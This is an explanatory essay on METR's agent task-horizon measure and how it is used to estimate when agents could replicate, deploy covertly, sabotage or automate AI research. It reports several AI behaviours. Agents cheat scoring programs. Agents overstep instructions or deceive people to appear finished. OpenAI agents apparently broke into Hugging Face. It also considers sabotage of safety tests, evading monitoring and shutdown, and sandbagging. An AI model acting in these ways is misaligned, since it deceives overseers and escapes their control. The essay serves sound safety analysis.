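# Which agent task horizons would mark dangerous autonomy, and how much warning the trend gives

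## What a task horizon measures and what loss of control would take

A task horizon, or time horizon, is the length of task that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and continue until it submits an answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the measure in March 2025. The frontier horizon is the horizon of the best model at a given date. On software tasks, it has grown exponentially, from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about a human work week in November 2026.

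AI safety researchers watch the task horizon because it might help them predict when AI systems could escape human control. To escape, a system would have to do things like obtain money and computers or hide from the people who run it. These look like projects that take people days, weeks or months. If the horizon keeps growing at a steady rate, researchers could in principle choose the length at which an agent could complete such projects, then use the trend to estimate when agents will reach it.

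### From timed people to a fitted curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes. Writing custom graphics processor code to speed up a tool that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program scores the result.

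The people who set these lengths are professionals with about five years' experience on average. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and pays bonuses for speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Individual times are noisy, and METR (2026) estimated that 80% of them fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, it included 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Only five of those had human times, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

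Agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six or eight times each, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated its way past the scoring program and mark those as failures. For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

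Here $p$ is the predicted chance of success, $t$ is how long the task takes a human, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ is a slope that sets how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, $p$ is one half for any slope. Setting $p = 0.8$ and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon, $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

In an invented example, an agent makes 100 attempts at each of four task lengths. It succeeds 94 times on 15-minute tasks, 80 times on one-hour tasks, 50 times on four-hour tasks and 20 times on 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are then about 16 to 1, 4 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4, so each fourfold increase in length divides the odds by about four. A curve with $h$ = 4 hours and $\beta$ = 1 fits all four results. The agent's 50% horizon is four hours, and its 80% horizon is one hour.

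With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with a slope of about 0.86 it is a fifth. Real agents have mostly stayed near that range. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and both doubled at almost the same rate. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, METR measured 2 hours 42 minutes at 50% and about 30 minutes at 80%.

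A quarter to a fifth of the 50% horizon is a reasonable rule of thumb for the 80% horizon, but it is less reliable for later models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026 and an 80% horizon of only a little over one hour. Some of that gap arises because both figures come from a single fitted curve with two parameters, so a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell to nine hours despite the better results.

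Other curves that METR tried lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on a forum, argues instead that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high, because tasks of equal length differ widely in difficulty and METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty. The 50% horizons are therefore more certain, but higher-reliability horizons matter more for loss of control, because an agent working against people who want to stop it would need to be reliable. Nobody has a usable 99% horizon. Measuring one would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones, according to one of the method's main authors in a clarification from METR (2026).

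### How people misread the number

A task horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, as the questions and answers in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explain. An agent could finish a task that takes a person four hours in twenty minutes. It could also run for days on easy work, but that would not be evidence of a long horizon.

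A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up without talking to each other. METR's idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. A fraud made up of ten thousand similar messages may therefore need only a short horizon, even though it may add up to years of human labour, while an intrusion in which every step depends on the last may need a long one.

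The human in the comparison is a skilled newcomer, like a contractor on the first day. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a handful of real issues from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. If that ratio held generally, an eight-hour horizon would correspond to roughly half an hour to an hour and a half of an insider's time.

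A 50% horizon of two hours could mean that an agent always solves half of all two-hour tasks and never solves the rest, or that it solves each of them half the time. Actual results fall between the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the human testers, who could spend up to eight paid hours on a task, the testers had a horizon of about an hour and a half. The researchers think this is artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early, but it still shows that a 50% horizon of eight hours is a more demanding standard than "can do what a person does in a working day".

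The figure applies to software tasks. On tasks that require operating a computer by sight, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. Agents also do worse on the messy work of ordinary jobs than on tasks that a program can score.

Longer horizons are measured in working time rather than calendar time. A work week is 40 hours, a work month is 167 and a work year is 2,000. A one-month horizon is therefore less than a quarter of the about 730 hours in a calendar month. Going from an eight-hour day to a work week takes 2.3 doublings, from a week to a month 2.1, and from a month to a year 3.6. In March 2026 METR's suite contained no task longer than 30 hours, and by May METR was describing its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. It is also unclear what a much longer horizon would mean, because most projects that occupy people for months involve colleagues and a manager, and METR's tasks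 involve neither.

### Routes to loss of control

Definitions of loss of control differ mainly over whether people could regain control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the term for scenarios in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it more broadly, as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature for the safety organisation Apollo Research and found no agreed meaning. They instead proposed three degrees, based on an event's severity and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" does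 some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the example.

The broader sense of loss of control, in which AI systems act against human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them, is more useful for questions about warning. It includes a disaster that people eventually contain, which presumably takes less capable agents than a permanent one. The Singapore document also counts the gradual transfer of economic, cultural and governmental influence to AI systems. Task horizons have little bearing on that kind of loss, because much of the transfer could happen without any agent completing a long covert project. They matter when agents have to do difficult work to escape human control or stay outside it.

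One such case is rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources to run independently of people, and evade shutdown. An agent would have to earn or steal money, rent or break into computers, get copies of itself working there and keep them running while fraud investigators and police looked for them. Some of this is ordinary engineering, such as setting up a language model so that it keeps running through hardware failures, which METR estimated would take an expert more than 20 hours. Other parts are closer to running a criminal business. Existing agents can do parts of this work, and the Singapore document mentions some that earned cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation.

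Reliability matters a lot here because each step depends on the one before. If a plan has five stages, each with an 80% chance of success and no second try, the plan succeeds about a third of the time. At 50% per stage, it succeeds about 3% of the time. An agent that can fail undetected and try again has much better odds, as do many copies trying at once, so the relevant success rate depends on how often failure leads to discovery.

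A rogue deployment can happen without the agents leaving the company that made them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, defines it as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Agents inside a developer may already have computers and credentials, so they can skip much of the purchasing and theft that replication requires. They still have to start the unauthorised work, hide it from monitoring systems and staff, and keep it running despite attempts to shut it down. A small deployment that lasts until somebody looks closely takes modest work, but withstanding a determined search takes much more, and METR grades deployments by this robustness.

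Sabotage inside a developer may need the least work of any route. An agent with legitimate access could tamper with safety test results or weaken monitoring code while doing an assigned job. METR worries that undetected sabotage would leave people less able to deal with later, more capable systems. It left general sabotage out of its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, partly because it found it hard to decide which kinds should count. Task horizons are a poor guide to this route because METR's tasks mostly test whether an agent can build something that works. A harmful change may be only a few lines long, and the hard part is knowing which lines matter and getting them past a reviewer.

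Automation of AI research is a different sort of danger because it doesn't require any system to disobey anyone. It means AI doing enough of AI development to speed it up greatly. METR's 2025 criterion was making researchers more than ten times faster than they would be without AI. This could bring forward the abilities that the other routes need and leave people less time to respond. The AI would have to do most of a research engineer's work with very little supervision. METR reasons that if people still have to spend a tenth as long checking code as they would have spent writing it, the speed-up cannot exceed ten times, even if the AI's own work takes no time. Getting past ten therefore requires agents good enough that people stop checking most of the agents' work.

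METR treats replication and research automation as the two main precursors of an AI takeover. It considers the overall risk low while agents can do neither, though it allows that sabotage could make a takeover possible without them. For rogue deployments, it asks whether agents have the means, motive and opportunity. A task horizon is evidence only about means, so a model with a year-long horizon might have no motive to escape, and a model with a day-long horizon might still have the opportunity.

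Even as a measure of means, a task horizon is useful as a warning only when someone ties it to the work just described. That requires knowing which horizon would suffice for that work (the danger horizon) and how much notice people would have before frontier agents reach it.

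## Setting the dangerous length by how long human projects take

One way to choose a danger horizon is to ask how long the dangerous work would take people. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A harmful outcome, such as rogue replication, requires someone to complete certain projects.
2. Skilled people would need a known amount of time for those projects.
3. An agent whose task horizon covers that time can do them.
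4. Therefore, that amount of time is the danger horizon.

This method is appealing because it replaces a strange question (when does an AI system become dangerous?) with one that managers answer every week (how long will this project take?). But every step is open to objection, and some objections imply a longer dangerous length while others imply a shorter one.

### Objections to the premises

The list of required projects is based on how a person would do the job, and an agent may have a shorter way. An agent already working inside a developer doesn't have to buy computers, and sabotage may take only a few lines of code. Some requirements still hold whether a person or an agent does the job, since a system that runs independently of people needs computers and some way to pay for them. This argument is stronger for replication than for sabotage, and even for replication it shows only that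 an agent able to do the listed projects would be dangerous, not that an agent unable to do them is safe. The resulting figure is therefore closer to an upper estimate of the danger horizon.

Nobody really knows how long these projects take, because nobody has timed experts doing them. The nearest human comparisons, such as start-ups and criminal enterprises, leave a skewed record because failed start-ups and undetected crimes are easy to miss. METR also has to estimate the length of most of its longest tasks. It points out that its tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even errors that grow with task length would barely change the doubling time. But the doubling time comes from a slope fitted to many tasks, whereas a danger horizon is a single length, so if the estimate behind it is five times too low, the danger horizon is also five times too low.

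The claim that a long enough horizon is sufficient has drawn the most criticism. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a forum essay, objects that time is a poor measure of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. One commenter replied that the essay asks for too much theory, because a language model's prediction error tracks its usefulness and people rely on that, even though nobody can derive from first principles why it should.

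The data mostly support that reply for METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of a task's human length accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success. But on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, even though price should be a decent proxy for engineers' hours. One of the horizon method's main authors wrote in METR's clarification that the reason is still unknown.

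The same essay also objects that METR's tasks all have precise success criteria that a program can check, but nobody can write down in advance what solving a truly new problem will look like. Kwa and colleagues tested something close to this by rating their tasks for "messiness", with factors such as novelty, limited resources and a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. This is good evidence that the trend isn't limited to tidy tasks. It supports the anchoring argument much less, because that argument also requires that an agent with a one-month horizon on METR's tasks be capable of a month-long dangerous project, and a similar rate of improvement doesn't establish that.

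### The lengths people have chosen

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed an influential scale of this kind in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Ngo suggested treating it as a matter of degree, calling a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time *t*.

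A one-hour AGI would beat experts at sitting exams, diagnosing patients and most other white-collar tasks. A one-day AGI would also beat them at negotiating business deals and developing new apps. A one-month AGI would beat them at founding a start-up, supervising large projects, writing an operating system and making new scientific discoveries. A one-year AGI would beat people at "basically everything", because even longer projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, can almost always be divided into parts that don't need the full context.

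Ngo had several reasons for using time as the measure. Staying coherent over a long period is hard even for people. A language model drifts further from anything in its training as an episode goes on, and training on long tasks takes more computing power and calendar time. None of these reasons is about danger, and Ngo did not name a length at which systems become dangerous.

Kwa and colleagues came closer to doing so in METR's 2025 paper. To forecast when AI might be capable of great economic value and "potential catastrophic actions", they picked a horizon of one work month, or 167 hours. One reason was that, on Ngo's scale, a one-month AGI would exceed human performance at founding start-ups, building large software applications and making discoveries. The other was that new hires begin to finish onboarding and do valuable work after around a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might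 be able to pick up context on the job as an employee does, and then do work that depends on it.

Neither reason is very strong. A t-AGI has to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks, whereas an agent reaches a 50% horizon of the same length by completing half of a set of software tasks. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and forecast only a one-month horizon on software, but the start-ups and discoveries are tied to the stricter t-AGI standard. Their own source for onboarding time gives a range from a few weeks to more than a year. They are suitably cautious, concluding only that they could not rule out that a system capable of one-month tasks would be transformative, possibly with the ability to do catastrophic harm. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* turns this into a different, stronger claim, that catastrophic harm requires a one-month horizon.

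Anthropic used a much shorter length for a different purpose. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a public commitment about which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The October 2024 version set a threshold for models that could automate AI research. To show that a model was below this threshold, Anthropic considered it enough to show that the model fell short of an easier checkpoint, "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks". Anthropic reasoned that a model that couldn't do those tasks couldn't do a researcher's work. The thresholds themselves had no length attached. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), one was the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and the other was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. Anthropic aimed to have nearly finished stronger protections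 against theft of its models by the time a model reached the checkpoint, and promised to begin testing for the full thresholds at that point.

In practice, Anthropic had only a few tests to represent "a wide range" of tasks. For Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, it used 42 software problems expected to take engineers more than an hour to fix, and one METR task about removing near-duplicate lines from a file. Opus 4 solved 16.6 of the 42 problems on average, below the bar of half. It succeeded in 15 of 46 trials on the METR task, above the bar of 20%, and Anthropic declared that test saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out. METR's 50% horizons for frontier models then rose through the whole two-to-eight-hour range between mid-2025 and early 2026.

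Once models have passed a checkpoint, it can't show that they lack the greater ability beyond it, so Anthropic had to judge more directly whether models had reached the researcher threshold. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month.

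The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contain no task length. The threshold for AI research is now met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. A separate threshold covers systems with enough access and capacity for subterfuge that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with irreversible consequences. These tests are much closer to the outcomes people fear, but they are harder to run, and a company that waits to see the rate of progress double will learn of the danger rather late. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

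METR's month is more than 80 times as long as the lower end of Anthropic's checkpoint, but the two don't contradict each other. Anthropic picked a length below which it felt safe, as METR did with a 20-hour bound in November 2025. Kwa and colleagues picked the month as a length above which they could no longer exclude catastrophe. Someone could accept both and still not know where between them the danger horizon lies.

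### One project, several answers

Even if all three premises hold, "the time the projects take" can mean the longest indivisible part, the total hours of work, or the time from start to finish. Suppose some agents keep an unauthorised operation funded and running for six months. Nobody has published human timings for such a project, so the hours below are invented. The only outside guide is METR's estimate of over 20 hours for the first row. The right-hand column gives the longest piece that one worker would have to finish without handing it to someone else.

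| Component | Total hours | Longest single piece |
|---|---:|---:|
| Getting the software running reliably | 40 | 40 |
| Obtaining computing capacity | 40 | 40 |
| Establishing a source of income | 120 | 120 |
| Running that source of income, 10 hours a week | 260 | 10 |
| Routine maintenance, 5 hours a week | 130 | 5 |
| Recovering from three serious disruptions | 120 | 40 |
| Reviewing the overall plan, 2 hours a week | 52 | 2 |
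| **Whole project** | **762** | **120** |

The longest indivisible component gives a danger horizon of 120 hours, or three work weeks. The sum of the components gives 762 hours, or about four and a half work months. Six months of elapsed time gives 1,002 hours if only working hours count, and about 4,380 if every hour of the day counts. Starting from a horizon of one work week (40 hours), agents would need about 1.6 doublings to reach 120 hours, 4.3 to reach 762, 4.6 to reach 1,002 and 6.8 to reach 4,380.

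Elapsed time is the easiest of these to reject, because a task horizon measures work and a good part of any six-month project is waiting. Elapsed time also matters because a longer operation gives other people more chances to notice it, but that belongs in the estimate of how many disruptions the agents will have to survive.

Whether to use the longest component or the sum depends on how well one worker can take over from another. Running the source of income for 26 weeks looks like 26 small tasks, much as METR counts a thousand separate mathematics problems as a thousand short tasks. But the research group Epoch AI argues that real-world tasks tend to come in bundles that are hard to separate. Whoever deals with a disruption in the fifth month may need to know why somebody made an odd choice in the first month. Allowing two hours for the weekly review also assumes that good records can bring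 a new reviewer up to date. If the reviewer needs to have followed the operation from the beginning, the review isn't a two-hour task, and the danger horizon moves towards 762 hours.

The 120-hour answer also takes for granted that failure is cheap. By definition, an agent with a 50% horizon of 120 hours has an even chance of establishing the source of income. If its success curve has a slope of 1, it has a 75% chance at each of the five 40-hour pieces (the software, the computing capacity and the three disruptions). Assume that the outcomes are independent, that the routine work never goes badly wrong and that the agent gets no second tries. Its chance of completing all six is then

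$$0.5 \times 0.75^5 \approx 0.12.$$

An agent would need a 50% horizon of about 430 hours, or roughly two and a half work months, to have even odds of completing the whole project. If it can fail without being noticed and try again, the requirement falls back towards 120 hours. So even for one project with agreed hours and easy handovers, the danger horizon could reasonably range from three weeks to two and a half months of work.

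The row for disruptions is the least certain, because it depends on how hard other people try to stop the system. In 2023 Ngo predicted that by the end of 2025 AI systems would pass the replication tests then in use, but would not be able to copy themselves out of secure servers or avoid detection by cloud providers who tried to find them. These tasks are nominally the same project but differ greatly in difficulty. A small rogue deployment that uses the developer's own computers and lasts only a few days needs no income and may never meet a serious disruption. Most of the table doesn't apply to it, and the remaining tasks take a work week or less.

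### Cases that strain the method

A week of well-specified programming and a week of negotiation both take 40 hours, but extra time will usually let a programmer finish, while it may not help a negotiator whose counterpart doesn't want a deal on any terms. METR's 40-to-100-fold gap between software and visual computer use shows how far an agent's horizon can differ between kinds of work. If an agent's negotiating horizon were 40 times shorter than its software horizon, an agent that could do a week of programming could manage about an hour of negotiation. A project that required a week of negotiation would then call for a software horizon of 1,600 hours, or nearly ten work months. The danger horizon therefore depends on the kind of work agents do worst, provided that the project needs that work and agents can't pay or trick a person into doing it.

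A fixed success rate is also an odd standard for negotiation. If experienced negotiators reach a deal in 30% of such cases, an agent that does the same is as good as they are but misses a 50% standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing agents with the success rate that people achieve at each task length. This partly answers the objection that an agent with a 50% success rate is too unreliable to be dangerous, since people who attempt risky projects also fail often, and a criminal group that usually fails can still do great harm.

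Two tasks of the same length may differ in how hard they are for AI, even when both are solitary desk work. A commenter on Ngo's post contrasted a month spent summarising a 10,000-page book with a month spent on research for a new kind of laser sensor, where the engineer has to develop concepts that exist nowhere else. The commenter thought the summary was within easy reach of language models and the research was not. Ngo agreed that models would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but expected the gaps to be smaller than people would think without the scale. The anchoring argument still holds if the spread is modest, but it is weaker if the hard tasks lag by several doublings, because dangerous projects may well be among them.

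A scale based on how long one person takes doesn't fit team projects. A project that takes ten people a month uses 1,670 hours of work, but it doesn't necessarily need an agent with a ten-month horizon. If the work divides cleanly, ten copies of an agent with a one-month horizon could do it. Otherwise, the agents also have to coordinate, which METR's tasks don't test. Ngo suggested extending the scale to "(t,n)-AGI", a system that beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*, and pictured superintelligence as a system that beats all eight billion people working together for a year. Nobody has measured how large a group an AI system can beat.

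Some projects have no human length because no person has ever completed one. Staying hidden while coordinating thousands of copies of oneself might be an example. An analyst can break such a project into familiar parts and add up the hours, but the doubt is usually about the part without a precedent. The total may also be misleadingly large if the work is easy to split up, as in METR's example of searching ten million words for one detail. An agent might find an unprecedented project fairly easy because it is fast and can be in many places at once, and an estimate in human hours would not reflect that.

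The same project also takes some experts longer than others. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and the agents' success matched what the contractors' times would predict. Anyone estimating a danger horizon therefore needs to know how many hours a capable newcomer would take. Specialists who study fraud or computer intrusions will tend to think of how long the work takes someone who already does it for a living. If they say 40 hours and the same ratio applies, the matching task horizon is 200 to 720 hours, or just over one to just over four work months. The ratio is only a rough guide, and it shrinks if the agent has already learned its surroundings. An agent that has spent months working inside an AI developer may know them as well as any maintainer.

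## Day-long horizons: the safety verdicts and what agents then did

METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 is the clearest case of an evaluator using a task horizon to argue that AI agents were not yet dangerous. The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR also wanted its verdict to cover the next six months, because replication or research automation could begin inside a developer before the public saw the model. It therefore estimated the longest horizon that OpenAI's models could plausibly reach by April 2026, and concluded that agents at that level were unlikely either to replicate on their own or to make AI researchers more than ten times faster.

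### How METR arrived at 20 hours

METR started by resampling its data at random many times, a technique known as bootstrapping. Each resample gave a slightly different horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models. METR then assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use 60 days before the release, and extended the growth from that earlier date. If growth is exponential, each resample gives a projection of

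$$H(T) = h \times 2^{(T+60)/d}$$

where $h$ is the model's horizon in that resample, $T$ is the number of days since the release and $d$ is the doubling time in days. For each future date METR took the 97.5th percentile of these projections, so only one resample in forty came out higher. For April 2026 the result was 13 hours 25 minutes.

This was a cautious figure. Late April is about 160 days after the release, so adding the 60-day shift gives 220 days of growth. Starting from 2 hours 42 minutes, a seven-month doubling time gives about five and a half hours, and a four-month one about nine and a half. Reaching 13 hours 25 minutes from the same start would require doubling about every 95 days. A six-month doubling time would also be enough if the model's true horizon were at the top of its confidence interval.

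METR thought most other ways of extending the trend would also stay below 20 hours, and it judged that agents at that level would still fall short of both dangers. The 20-hour bound is therefore the top of a forecast, and METR's judgment does not cover models that pass it. METR did not derive the bound by timing the work that replication requires, and it never claimed that agents become dangerous at 21 hours.

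METR based its reasoning partly on what such agents would still fail to do. An agent with a horizon under 20 hours would probably fail more than half the time at longer jobs, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it failed all five attempts at writing a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and all five at building a text adventure game. METR expected 80% horizons to be about a quarter as long as 50% horizons, so agents would also fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks. It argued that replication would require far greater reliability in more complex operations, with police and fraud investigators working against the agents.

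METR also relied on its experience of agents outside benchmarks. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when they had to stock a vending machine or organise a simple party. In early 2025, when models already had horizons of about an hour, METR found that AI gave experienced open-source developers little or no productivity gain, even on short tasks. It therefore treated the horizon as a rough upper estimate of what agents could do in the real world.

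These reasons are fairly good evidence that an agent with a 13-hour horizon could not sustain itself while people hunted for it. But they aren't specific to 20 hours, and they would have sounded about as convincing if the upper end of the forecast had been 30.

### The caveats

METR warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power could break the trend. It had been making projections for only about eight months. It also relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, including that training had not pushed the model to hide its reasoning and that OpenAI did not let the model do security-critical work without some human oversight. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the assessment before publication, but METR reported that the review did not change its conclusions.

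The model might also have underperformed on purpose. METR looked for signs of this in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found none, but it described its evidence as weak. METR thought sophisticated deception unlikely mainly because the model was unreliable and its score was consistent with its results on other benchmarks and with OpenAI's expectations.

How METR treated cheating affected the result more. It marked 14 runs as failures because the agent had cheated. Counting them as successes, and dropping seven tasks that reviewers considered faulty, would have raised the horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours. METR wrote that this still seemed far from concerning, which was reasonable for the model it tested. But if the April projection rose in the same proportion, it would reach about 26 hours, well above the bound.

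That scoring is too pessimistic. An agent that cheats hasn't shown it can do the task, and METR looked for faulty tasks only among the failures, which raises the estimate. Dropping the faulty tasks alone would move the projection to about 17 hours, still inside the bound. The safety margin was real, but it depended on excluding runs in which the agent cheated.

### How the projection compared with later models

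METR made its projection only for OpenAI's models, using the growth rate from OpenAI's earlier releases. Its verdict of very low takeover risk likewise applied to "on-trend agents developed by OpenAI". The figures below compare the projection with METR's later measurements, including those of Anthropic's models.

| Model or projection | Date | 50% horizon | Tasks in suite |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, original measurement | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 170 |
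| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, on the enlarged suite | November 2025 | 3 h 57 min | 228 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 228 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min | 228 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 228 |
| **Upper projection for OpenAI's models** | **April 2026** | **13 h 25 min** | **170** |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Spring 2026 | about 17 h | 228 |

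OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex stayed well below the projection. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came within an hour and a half of it two months before the projected date. Claude Mythos Preview passed it, but its horizon was too long for METR's suite to measure reliably.

The change of suite makes the comparison less precise than it looks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was almost 50% longer on the enlarged suite, whereas Claude Opus 4.5's rose by only about 10%. The projection would be between 15 and 20 hours on the new scale, depending on which change is more typical. Claude Mythos Preview may therefore have been slightly above or below the projection.

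METR reasonably left Anthropic out because it was assessing an OpenAI model. But anyone who took the assessment to mean that AI agents in general would be safe until April was assuming OpenAI would stay at the frontier. A developer's assessment of its own model has the same limitation, because a rival's agents could replicate even if its own can't.

METR overestimated how reliable the agents would be. It assumed that the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon, which would have put it at more than three hours when the 50% horizon reached 13 hours. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was well below that, even on METR's more favourable calculation, so the safety case was stronger on this point than METR expected.

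### What METR found inside the companies

By early 2026 METR had stopped relying mainly on projections from a single model. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, METR assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used agents internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning, along with confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about the industry.

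METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges among its evidence on capabilities. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing an agent trying to operate without permission.

The best internal models completed almost all of METR's software tasks, even those that take a professional 10 or 20 hours, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, agents have to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original source code. They completed some versions of this task that would take people weeks.

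MirrorCode suits agents because they can easily check their progress. An agent can compare its program's output with the original's, correct any differences and try again as many times as it needs. Searching for software vulnerabilities and making code run faster offer similar feedback. METR found that agents were much weaker when they had to make strategic judgments, act stealthily or anticipate an opponent's actions.

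Some of the failures bear directly on replication, because an agent that can't earn money would have trouble paying for its own computers, even if it can rebuild weeks' worth of software. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days of internet access, $5,000 and an instruction to make as much money as possible. It made nothing across four runs. When Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco, the AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Its scheduling mistakes also closed the shop for three days.

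METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment. It did not think they could hide a large deployment from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

Such a deployment would probably have failed because surviving an investigation takes a long series of correct decisions, and one bad mistake can expose everything. Investigators can compare many kinds of records, so the agent's account of its actions would have to fit all of them. In METR's tests, agents made obvious errors and gave incoherent explanations. When the researcher at Anthropic wrote a set of covert strategies, half of them effective, the company's best models did little better than chance at identifying which ones were. The researcher estimated that a misaligned model trying to achieve anything significant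 would be caught within days, or at most weeks.

METR found that agents routinely overstepped their instructions or deceived people when a task was hard, usually to finish it or appear to have finished it. Extra computing power could help with that, which gives an agent a reason to start a small deployment even if it has no wish to escape. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

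This is more useful than the 20-hour bound for estimating danger horizons, because METR looked at agents in the places where they might do harm. A minimal rogue deployment seems to need a horizon of no more than a day or two of work on METR's software tasks, if the agent has some opportunity inside the developer. A robust deployment needs a longer horizon, or at least abilities that those tasks don't measure. METR expected robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

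The exercise had weaknesses as public oversight. Companies could withdraw silently before approving any disclosures, and METR let them redact or anonymise confidential information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It still stood by its conclusions and said that no company had a right to approve the public report.

Anonymity also prevents a proper check of the November projection. METR had shifted the trend by 60 days to allow for unreleased models. It found that the best internal models solved nearly all tasks of 10 to 20 hours, which suggests that at least one company was near the 20-hour bound by March, and perhaps beyond it. If that company was OpenAI, the projection was too low for the unreleased models it was meant to cover.

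### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

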